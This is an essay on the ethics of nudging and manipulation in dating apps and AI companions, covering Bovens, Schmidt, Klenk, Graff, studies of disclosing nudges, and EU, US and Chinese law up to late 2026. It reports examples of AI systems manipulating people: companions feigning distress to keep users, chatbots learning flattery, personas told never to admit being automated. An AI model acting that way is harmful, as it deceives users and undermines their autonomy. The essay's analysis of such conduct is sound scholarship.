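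A dating app has to show someone first, and even a random order would favour whoever landed at the top. Few users would want to sort through several thousand profiles unaided. Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that some nudges promote autonomy because they free people's limited time and attention for what they care about most.

The publicity test can also distinguish some rankings by their aims, which users cannot see on the screen. Amira's app could put Carl first because he is her most likely match, or Dev because his profile would keep her in the app longest. The company could comfortably tell her, "We put Carl first because we think you would like each other." It would be less comfortable saying, "We put Dev first because his profile should keep you here for five minutes."

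But planners apply the publicity test to themselves, and some are less easily embarrassed than others. Christian Rudder readily revealed his methods and motives after OkCupid had shown users false compatibility scores, but he could not have told those users beforehand without spoiling the experiment. A useful publicity test therefore has to specify when planners must be willing to disclose their methods and motives, and to whom.

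The premise about people's own standards is the weakest part of the argument when people are choosing a partner. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by the preferences a person would have after correcting her mistakes. Yet they rely on behavioural economics, where researchers find that people have no stable ranking of their options. A student probably has a settled wish to be healthy, but Amira has never met Carl, Bruno or Dev, and questionnaires could not predict whom speed daters would especially like. So she may have no preference among the three for the app to respect or violate.

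The need to arrange choices in some way does not justify any particular arrangement. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* that planners who intervene on purpose take on responsibilities that accidental influences do not create, and that passing the publicity test is not always enough to meet them.

### Announcing a policy and noticing a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal messages even when a government discloses them. For example, a government might announce that it will fight obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, too briefly for viewers to notice. The philosopher Bovens asks why this would be worse than rearranging a cafeteria, since the government could announce either plan.

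Bovens answers by distinguishing two kinds of openness. "Type interference transparency" means that people know a planner uses a certain kind of technique, while "token interference transparency" means that they can recognise each use as it happens. People learn as much from an announcement about subliminal images as from one about nudges. If an announced campaign of subliminal images would still be wrong, then announcing nudges is not enough to make them acceptable. Bovens concludes that people must also be able to detect each individual nudge.

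He requires only that a watchful person could work out what the planner was trying to do and raise the alarm. That protects people who voted against the policy or don't want to be nudged. He does not ask for a sign beside the fruit. He thinks these techniques "work best in the dark", so a sign might weaken the nudge.

Bovens leaves open how watchful the person must be and how much she must know. The standard is easy to apply in a cafeteria because the fruit and the cream puffs are both in view. Hinge's public page about its matching system gives users some transparency of the first kind. But it does not help Amira recognise a particular nudge, because her feed shows neither the rule behind it nor the people it left out. In that respect, her situation is closer to the carrot-eaters' than to a cafeteria customer's. Unlike the carrot-eaters, though, she consciously sees what the app shows her,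 so she can judge Carl for herself.

### Hausman and Welch's objection

In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected to nudging even when it benefits people. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, quotes their comparison between a driver who has to wear a seat belt and a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver may resent the law, but she knows about it and has made up her own mind. The other man has lost some control over how he makes up his. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

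1. Liberty in a broad sense includes control over one's own deliberation, and not only a range of options.
2. A planner who exploits flaws in someone's judgement takes over part of that control.
3. Chance influences may sway people just as strongly, but only a deliberate influence "imposes the will of one agent on another".
4. So deliberate nudges of this kind can threaten liberty even if they leave every option open.

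Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch's stronger statement that, to the extent nudges are attempts to undermine a person's control over her deliberation, they are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion. But many nudges may not undermine that control much. Hausman and Welch have in mind policies that take advantage of people's "psychological foibles", a phrase that Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* If Amira stops after the first few profiles because she has to get up in the morning, she is being sensible. The app is using her lack of time and information, which gives it a kind of power over her but doesn't obviously exploit bad reasoning. The objection applies more clearly to the companion apps that play on users' curiosity to delay a goodbye.

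### Schmidt's defence and its limits for companies

Schmidt, a political philosopher, accepts that it is bad for some people to be able to impose their will on others. He calls this "alien control", meaning power over a person's life that the person does not control. But interference need not involve alien control. Suppose a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, and they agree that he can have it back with a day's notice. She interferes with what he eats, but he remains in charge because he can take back the key.

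Schmidt argues that governments can nudge people without dominating them. He holds that power over people is acceptable if they suitably control it, that such control requires openness and democratic oversight, and that government nudges can have both. Critics mostly deny that nudges can be open enough. Schmidt replies that few people could explain how safety rules shaped their car or why a particular medicine needs a prescription, but anyone willing to make a reasonable effort could find out. He proposes the same standard for nudges, under which people should be able to learn which kinds are in use and then infer individual cases. Some nudges, such as changing a form from "tick to join" to "tick to leave", are easier to understand than policies such as the European Union's farm policy.

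The comparison is persuasive as a defence of nudges relative to other policies. It is weaker as a defence of nudges themselves, because someone could conclude that citizens don't properly control drug regulation either. A vote also gives a person much less control than the man has over his cupboard, because she can't stop a nudge she detests while most of her neighbours like it.

Schmidt's argument counts against dating app companies, because he holds that private firms' nudges are typically neither open nor under democratic control, and that governments should therefore contain them. Amira can stop her app from ranking people for her by deleting it, but that gives her no control over how it ranks them, and another app would rank people too.

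### Whether a watchful person could notice

The philosophers Ivanković and Engelen try to say what Bovens's watchful person must be able to do. They sort nudges partly by when people notice them. Shoppers see a red or green label on food before it influences them. Drivers brake for a pothole painted on the road and realise afterwards that it is fake. Most patients never notice that a doctor has described an operation by its survival rate instead of its death rate.

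Ivanković and Engelen prefer a society in which people can become watchful when something matters to them, with some education about how nudges work and a public register of the ones governments use. One alternative, accepting only nudges that an inattentive person could spot, would rule out nearly all those that work unnoticed. Another, training everyone to spot every nudge, would leave them no attention for anything else. A third, relying on a few expert whistleblowers, would make everyone else dependent on them.

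They argue that some hidden nudges are permissible, assuming that people benefit from not having to think about every choice and tend to notice when something pushes them against a strong preference. On this view, people who can then look up what is happening and resist keep their autonomy while enjoying the convenience.

The assumption about noticing is the most likely to fail for relationships. Ivanković and Engelen draw on evidence that people scrutinise something that feels wrong. A diner who loves cake may well wonder why it is behind the salad. But if an app never shows Amira the man she would have liked best, nothing on her screen conflicts with her preferences, so nothing prompts her to look for a register. Ivanković and Engelen also think that a nudge people notice only afterwards is a problem in weighty decisions, such as buying a house. Choosing a partner is surely a weighty decision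 too.

De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, dispute that people must notice a nudge to resist it. Amira's case partly supports them, because she can turn Carl down for smoking without knowing why the app put him first. But being able to turn Carl down doesn't help her find Bruno.

### Whether manipulation must be hidden

People who are uneasy about nudges often call them manipulative. Philosophers usually place manipulation between force and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* treats it as an open question whether all influence between the two is manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity by depriving them of agency, and because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their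 lives. The second reason is strong when a chatbot gives someone advice about a brother it has never encountered, but it may be weaker when an app introduces strangers, since the app can have information about both people that neither has about the other.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, quotes the definition as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making" and adds that Susser and his colleagues require the hiding to be intentional. OkCupid's false scores fit this definition well. Under it, disclosure can end manipulation, because an influence that a person fully understands is no longer hidden.

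That seems too generous to some open influences. An AI companion that says it will suffer if the user leaves is fairly open about trying to keep her there, and she may recognise the guilt trip as she gives in to it. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at TU Delft, holds that manipulation need not be hidden. On his "indifference view", influence is manipulative when the influencer chooses it because it works and does not care whether it gives the other person good reasons. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), he argues that this view explains why disclosing how an algorithm works can itself be manipulative, and that it does so better than a rival theory based on people's vulnerabilities.

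The dating app Known, for example, wrote Marie Lansley a summary of her match and then asked her to pay for a meeting. If Known chose the wording because it helped users understand the match, the summary was an honest disclosure. If the company tested several versions and kept whichever sold the most meetings, the summary would be manipulation under Klenk's theory, even if every sentence was true. Lansley could not tell from reading it which had happened. The difficulty with the theory is that it also covers much ordinary advertising and some flirting, which are indifferent to reasons in the same way.

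### Whether manipulation must be intended

Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, uses an invented example to raise a different problem. Alice scrolls through a social media feed full of photos of friends at parties and begins to feel her own life is dull. The feed then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. She messages her friend Brandon, he agrees to come, and she buys two tickets. An algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing photos like these.

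If manipulation requires an intention, Alice was manipulated only if someone or something had that intention. Graff considers the company, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and its public statements are poor evidence of them. He also considers its employees, but perhaps none of them foresaw what the algorithm would do to Alice. That leaves the algorithm, and whether software can intend anything is even more controversial.

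Simply dropping the intention requirement would count too much as manipulation. Suppose Alice had seen no advertisement, and Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert while she was feeling low. She might have accepted for equally poor reasons, but nobody would say he had manipulated her. Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff discusses, separate the two cases by proposing that an influence counts as manipulation only if its tendency to have that effect helps explain why it occurred. Brandon would have sent the message whatever Alice's mood, whereas the feed looked as it did because such feeds produce clicks. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* defends an intention-free concept under which the algorithm is the manipulator and companies are responsible for taking precautions before they release it.

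Graff thinks this is on the right track but hard to apply, since nobody can fully explain why a neural network produced a given feed. He prefers to ask whether a company predictably and avoidably put people's autonomy at risk. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them all, whatever he intended and whether or not they fall ill.

On Graff's account, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit their wider plans. A false story on a feed threatens the first condition, while Alice's case mainly concerns the second. A concert may be a good way to spend an evening, but she had decided to spend her evenings learning French, and the feed keeps showing her alternatives when she is least likely to remember that decision. One such evening hardly matters, but a year of them could leave her with a life she doesn't recognise as her own choice.

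This approach suits cases where nobody seems to have planned the steering, such as Jack Luo's dating profile and the flattery that chatbots pick up in training. A developer who knows about such a pattern can be negligent without intending to manipulate anyone. The approach is weakest on how much risk is too much, because Graff offers warning signs but no threshold. He also presents his examples as illustrations of the danger, not as proof that feeds do more damage to people's plans than tiredness or talkative friends.

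His story also includes Brandon, whom he treats as a minor character. Brandon gets an invitation, and perhaps a closer friendship, because an algorithm predicted that Alice would click. He likes concerts, and the nudge doesn't obviously violate either of Graff's two conditions in his case. But he probably thinks Alice invited him because she wanted to see him.

### Nudges that adapt to each person

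In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for influence that software personalises and keeps adjusting as it collects more data about someone. A cafeteria, by contrast, offers every student the same line of food. A dating app that used hypernudges could detect that Amira looks at more profiles after an argument with her sister, and show her the most promising men at those times.

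Graff explains why this could affect autonomy more than a fixed nudge does. Feeds can respond to clicks, scrolling and cursor movements that a human observer would miss, and these plausibly reveal passing moods. A Facebook document leaked in 2017 described using teenagers' activity to work out when they felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertising. Even so, a company that could detect such moments would have a financial reason to use them, and its software could come to exploit them without anyone deciding it should.

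Personalisation also makes it harder for people to watch for nudges. Two students who compare notes about a cafeteria can discover the pattern, but two users of an adaptive app see different things, for reasons that may change from week to week. A public register could record that an app responds to users' moods, but it could not list every time the app did so.

But the same flexibility could give people more control. Schmidt points out that some personalised nudges let people choose whether and how they are nudged. An app could let Amira choose between a ranking by mutual interest and one that shows her a wider range of people, and the app could keep to her choice even when she is lonely. It would then adapt to her considered wishes, while Yeung's kind of system could adapt to her weaker moments.

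### What experiments on disclosure found

Bovens suspected that nudges work only when they are hidden. If so, planners would have to choose between disclosing a nudge and having it work. Researchers have tested this mainly with defaults, the options that apply unless people change them. One group sees only the default, and another also reads a message saying that the default may influence their choice.

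*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews these experiments. In an early one, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to make hypothetical choices about end-of-life treatment and found that telling them about the default did not significantly weaken its effect. Steffel and colleagues (2016), Bruns and colleagues (2018), Gråd and colleagues (2021) and Michaelsen's own team later tested other choices, some involving real money.

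| Experiments | Choices studied | People in each main comparison | Effect of disclosure on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steffel, 2016 | Included apartment features, food and sharing personal data | 104–222 | Fewer luxury apartment features, otherwise none detected |
| Bruns, 2018 | Giving away €8 of a €10 fee | 210–333 | None detected |
| Michaelsen's team, from 2020 | Included charity donations, extra survey work and apartment features | 188–702 | None detected |
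| Gråd, 2021 | Giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity | 311–323 | Donors fell from 62% to 50% under a default |

Gråd's team also disclosed two nudges that were not defaults, a moral appeal and a message about what other people do, and found that disclosure had no effect on donations. In a separate experiment with a lottery, disclosure did weaken the effect of a message about other people's choices.

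The largest synthesis is Bruns, Fillon and colleagues' *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), a meta-analysis of 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosure made people slightly more likely to do what the nudge encouraged, by 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people followed a hidden nudge, an effect of that size would mean about 55% followed a disclosed one.

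Even that small benefit may not be real. Two statistical corrections for small studies' tendency to report large effects reduced it to roughly zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also had a group without any nudge, Bruns and colleagues found no difference between hidden and disclosed versions. Another review of 87 tests, summarised by the University of Pennsylvania, found that disclosure helped in 38% and had no effect in 60%. Together, these results are good evidence that disclosure does not usually ruin a default, but they do little to show that it makes one work better.

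One reason to doubt that these results apply elsewhere is that participants may have gone along because researchers were asking. In many of the experiments, the nudge encouraged people to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay. In some disclosures, the researchers told them that going along would guarantee the research could succeed. Participants recruited online also depend on researchers to approve their work. A dating company that explained its ranking would not have the same influence over its users.

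### What it means when a disclosed nudge still works

These experiments measure the effect of telling people about a nudge, but people who are told do not always know about it. In several of the studies that Michaelsen reviews, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third noticed a preselected option without help, and pointing it out raised the share only to almost 60%. In another, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. If many people miss a disclosed nudge and many others notice a hidden one, the groups with and without disclosure will behave alike.

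Ivanković and Engelen point out that a nudge can keep working even when people do understand it, either because they agree with its aim, which leaves little to object to, or because they find it hard to resist. The average effect doesn't reveal which reason applies. The flattering chatbots that kept their influence despite warnings seem to have been hard to resist. Agreement more likely explains the influence of the identified bots in the network game, since their offers saved players money.

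Schmidt would accept some loss of effectiveness for the sake of openness, which seems right for relationships too. If a user would stop writing to someone once she learned why an app had recommended him, the recommendation worked only because she didn't know the reason, and its success rate doesn't justify hiding that reason from her.

In surveys, people who read descriptions of policies prefer open ones to hidden ones, but most of these surveys compare quite different policies, such as an information campaign and a default. People who faced a nudge in the experiments were less concerned. Telling them about it beforehand mostly didn't change their sense of autonomy or their satisfaction, and made them feel at most slightly more manipulated. Bruns and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no clear effect of disclosure on people's perceptions.

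In one experiment by Steffel's team and another by Michaelsen's, when people learned about the nudge only after they had chosen, their opinion of whoever was behind it fell. OkCupid told people at this worse time, correcting its false scores only after the test was over. These experiments suggest that a company has little to lose by disclosing an ordinary nudge at the start.

### Why the results may not carry over to relationships

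None of the choices Michaelsen reviews were about whom to meet, keep or drop. About 88% of the effects in the meta-analysis came from defaults, and only two effects came from field studies, both about food. Most of the choices were imaginary or had low stakes. People may not care enough to resist a default that loses them a few cents, but they might care a good deal if they learned that an app had been choosing whom they date to benefit the company that runs it.

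A default also leaves the alternative visible. A person who learns that the donation box was ticked for her can untick it. But even if Amira learns that her app ranks people by how long she will spend looking at them, she cannot choose Bruno, because the app has not shown him to her. She would also need a way to act on the disclosure, such as a different ranking or a way to see whom the app had left out. Otherwise she might go along with the nudge only because she could not refuse it, and an experimenter would record that disclosure had made no difference.

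In the experiments, only one person was making a choice and needed to be informed. When an app moves Carl up Amira's list, it affects how many women see Carl, and it moves Bruno down. A notice on Amira's screen informs neither man. If she responds to it by ignoring the app's first suggestion every evening, Carl loses a chance because of a message he never saw. Donation experiments have no equivalent, because it makes no difference to a charity which donor noticed the ticked box.

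Finally, people may value a friendship or a marriage partly for how it began, whereas a donation does the same good however the donor came to give it. A couple who have been married for ten years might discover that they first wrote to each other because OkCupid had shown them a false 90% match score. Bovens was writing about food and pensions, but his questions can be asked here too. He asks whether a preference that began with a nudge fits with the rest of what a person wants, and whether it would last without the nudge. If it does both, he considers it genuine, and he argues that a preference can be fully rational even if the person did not acquire it autonomously. The couple pass easily, because they have had ten years to get to know each other and the score stopped influencing them long ago.

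Most relationships also begin with something neither person chose, such as a seat on a train or a shared office, and that does not make them less one's own. Hausman and Welch would answer that a seat on a train has no purpose, whereas OkCupid showed the couple the number to see what they would do. Bovens also has some doubts about cases where a nudge leads people towards something they did not believe was good for them. The couple could reasonably resent OkCupid without regretting their marriage.

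Their reaction might be different if the falsehood had concerned one of them. Suppose the wife fell for her husband's letters, which a chatbot had written. The letters were her evidence of what he was like and how he felt about her. By now she has much better evidence, so the marriage might again pass Bovens's test. But she has also lost something she thought he had given her, and he let her believe he had. He could have told her in the first week, when he might have lost a second date by admitting it.

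## What the law now requires

None of the main laws in the European Union, the United States or China bans the covert steering of relationships as such, but several cover parts of it, such as lying to customers or hiding that a speaker is software. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies but does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man who courts a woman with letters written by a chatbot has no duty under the Act to tell her.

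| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation by AI | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people they are dealing with AI | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Deceptive design, explaining recommendations | Fully applies since February 2024 |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive treatment of consumers | In force |
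| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative and addictive design | Proposed in November 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | In force |
| California bot law | Hidden bots in sales and elections | In force since July 2019 |
| California companion-chatbot law | AI companions | In force since January 2026 |
| China's recommendation rules | Notice of algorithms, right to switch them off | In force since March 2022 |
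| China's rules on human-like AI | Emotional AI services | In force since July 2026 |

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Of these rules, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

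1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have.
4. Her decision causes significant harm to her, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

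The first condition excludes some steering. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The definition would probably not cover OkCupid's match formula, which was a short calculation written by its staff, but it would cover a ranking that learns from millions of past likes.

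The Act does not define the three kinds of technique in the second condition, but the Commission's guidelines do. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like the flashed pictures of carrot-eaters in Bovens's example. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

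Under these definitions, manipulation need not be hidden or intended, two points that philosophers dispute. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an AI companion's open guilt trip could qualify. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings from people during training, much as chatbots learn to flatter. However, the second condition is not met if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The resulting test resembles Graff's proposal to ask whether a company predictably and avoidably put people's autonomy at risk.

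The third condition separates manipulation from lawful persuasion. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if they rely on transparent algorithms and on preferences and controls that users can set. Secretly reading customers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy counts as manipulation. An app that waited until Amira had argued with her sister before showing her its most promising men would be closer to the second example. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but when the influence is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on one person.

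Most steering of relationships would fail the fourth condition. The Commission's guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and judge its significance by severity, scale, duration, reversibility, cumulative effect and the vulnerability of those affected. A companion app that makes users so dependent that some become suicidal could meet the threshold, but an app that uses a human-like manner to keep people engaged would not if it causes no serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The farewell tactics that kept people talking for another minute and a half would probably not meet it either, unless their effects accumulated into serious harm over months.

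The law counts harm to "another person", which could include someone like Sam, whose sister Leila sent him a distant message on a chatbot's advice. But losing a friendship or missing out on a partner is not itself a category of harm, so an authority would have to show that the person suffered serious psychological damage and that the AI's technique plausibly led to it.

The app studio with the fake personas would easily have met the first three conditions if it had operated in Europe. Whether it met the fourth would depend on how much its users lost and how distressed they were. Anthropic did not report either, but the large number of victims would count against the studio.

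Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the AI causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it can still breach Article 5(1)(a).

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly because violating them carries the Act's highest fines. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI and added prohibited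 practices, but the ban on manipulation was already in force.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whether or not the system causes harm. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not delay it. The only extension under Article 50 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and has now ended.

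Under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to inform applies when an AI system is designed for a genuine two-way exchange and communicates directly with a natural person. People must get a clear notice from the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The studio's personas would clearly have broken this rule, because they were instructed never to admit being automated. The gig workers who chose from three AI-written replies are a harder case. According to *Always read the label*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission excludes AI that reaches people only through a human intermediary, but a human contribution does not automatically remove the duty to disclose. A woman who picks a drafted reply for her own date is probably an intermediary, but a company that employs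 someone to tap whatever its software suggests has a weaker claim to the exception.

Reed Smith reports that, under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, an AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and name the person or organisation it acts for. It may have to identify itself again at important points in the conversation. The exemption for personal use does not remove this duty, because the exemption protects the person using the agent and the duty falls on the provider. Providers of free and open-source software such as OpenClaw also have this duty if the system falls under Article 50.

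Article 50(1) requires a notice only when an AI system interacts with a person. It does not require one when two people's agents assess each other on a site like MoltMatch, or when AI works only in the background, as in a ranking system that chooses which people a user sees.

The European Commission approved the text of these guidelines in July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. Article 50 is binding whether or not the guidelines have been adopted.

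### Deceptive design and recommender systems

Rankings come under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms whether or not they use AI. Article 25 bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions. Article 25(2) excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Most of what a dating company does to its customers falls under one or both, so the ban may not apply to a false match score, though its wording seems broad enough.

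Article 27 is more useful because it requires a platform to state in its terms, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system and any options users have to change them. The platform must name the criteria that matter most and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a dating app ranks people mainly by how long it predicts a user will look at them, it should disclose that in its terms. But the article does not require numerical weights, and a company might describe predicted viewing time as "predicted interest". Like Hinge's public page, the terms would not explain why Dev came first for Amira tonight.

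Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's traits or behaviour. The Commission designates a platform as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn has that status, while Tinder and Hinge do not. Farah, the accountant looking for contacts, therefore has a right to suggestions made without profiling. Amira has no such right, although finding a partner may matter more to her than a LinkedIn contact does to Farah.

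Articles 25 and 27 apply to ordinary dating apps but exempt most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. They also cover only services that make users' information available to a potentially unlimited public. An app that anyone can join normally meets this test, even if it requires registration, but a matchmaker whose staff decide whom to admit may not. Services that make one introduction at a time, like Overtone, might also argue that they never publish a profile. If that argument succeeded, the most selective services would be required to explain the least.

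### EU consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law fills part of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken, such as buying a subscription. It covers offline and online traders of any size and does not require significant harm. A trader can breach it even with accurate information if the presentation is misleading. Known's summary of Marie Lansley's match could be true in every sentence and still be unlawful if it gave her a false impression that led her to pay for a meeting.

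On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban is worded similarly to Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply beyond platforms and would not exclude practices that consumer law already covers. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

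Two changes in wording could matter for relationships. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A false score that kept someone on a free app could then count as influencing such a decision, even if she never paid. Vulnerability would also include misfortunes serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which might cover a bereavement or a painful divorce.

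The proposal is narrower on advertising. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured banning personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's advertising article. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when AI agents are involved. Consumer law protects a trader's customers, so it would do little for someone like Sam, who has bought and used nothing.

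### Federal and state law in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule on manipulation by AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

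Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair without being deceptive if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC usually looks for financial loss or risks to health and safety, so a case based only on an evening spent with someone poorly matched would be difficult. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, but many states' consumer laws let them bring similar claims.

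California's bot law is much narrower. It applies when someone uses a bot to communicate with a Californian online, intends to mislead that person about the bot being artificial, and does so to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The studio's personas fit the law's description closely, since they posed as women to sell coins. Jack Luo's agent doesn't fit it, because it wasn't selling anything or campaigning.

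California's newer law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is not one. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and disclose again that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

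Other states impose similar duties. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours in a long one, that they are not talking to a human. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they disclose that it is not. In many consumer transactions, Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a customer clearly asks. Paul could have relied on this rule if he had lived in Utah and asked one of the personas whether she was real.

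Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, limits how chatbots can steer minors, in addition to requiring disclosure that the chatbot is AI. It targets techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including feigned distress when the user wants to leave and replies that promote isolation from family or friends. The law takes effect in January 2027, and these limits protect only minors.

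### China's rules on recommendations and human-like AI

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require more disclosure about steering than any American law discussed here. Services must tell users prominently that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. The duty to state a purpose is directly relevant to an app that ranks people to keep users online. The rules also forbid algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending.

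Services must let users turn off recommendations or choose a version that does not rely on their personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the labels the algorithm uses to describe them. On a dating app, a user who switches off the ranking might get a list ordered by distance or age, and would have to decide whether that was worth losing the useful predictions. The app could still use its ranking to decide who sees her.

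Fines under these rules are small, generally between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), although other laws can add heavier penalties. The rules cover services provided in mainland China, so they probably did not apply to the studio's apps for Americans.

Since 15 July 2026, separate measures have applied to AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers must make clear that users are dealing with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They must not damage users' real relationships by fostering dependence, or manipulate users' emotions so that they make unreasonable decisions. Regulators will have to decide what counts as damage to a relationship. The term needs limits, because it could otherwise cover a chatbot that encourages a woman to leave an abusive partner. Ordinary work assistants generally fall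 outside the measures, so an agent that handles someone's messages may not be covered.

### Three cases under these rules

Two examples show how these rules differ. In the first, a dating site tells two people that they are a 90% match when its formula gives 30%. In the second, Amira's app ranks Dev first because he will keep her in the app longest, without telling her why.

The third involves an agent that manages Marta's messages. Her old friend Ruth writes every few weeks. Marta usually takes days to answer, so the agent learns to treat Ruth's messages as unimportant and stops reminding Marta about them. After a year, Ruth gives up, although the agent has told no lies and has never written to her.

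| Rule | False match score | Hidden ranking goal | Lapsed friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Probably not | Only with significant harm | Very unlikely |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | No | No | No |
| DSA, Articles 25 and 27 | Mostly left to consumer law | Yes, on covered platforms | No |
| EU consumer law | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, for Marta only |
| US federal law | Yes, if material | If it makes other claims misleading | If the provider misled Marta |
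| California's bot and companion laws | No | No | No |
| China's 2022 rules | Possibly | Yes | Possibly, for Marta only |
| China's human-like AI rules | No | No | Probably not |

Traditional consumer law deals best with the false score, because it can treat the score as a false claim about the service OkCupid was selling, without having to show manipulation. OkCupid's main defence would be that the score did not influence any decision the law protects, but its own results would weaken that argument, since people shown a 90% score were more likely to send a message. The manipulation ban adds little here, because the formula may not be AI and a few wasted messages are not significant harm.

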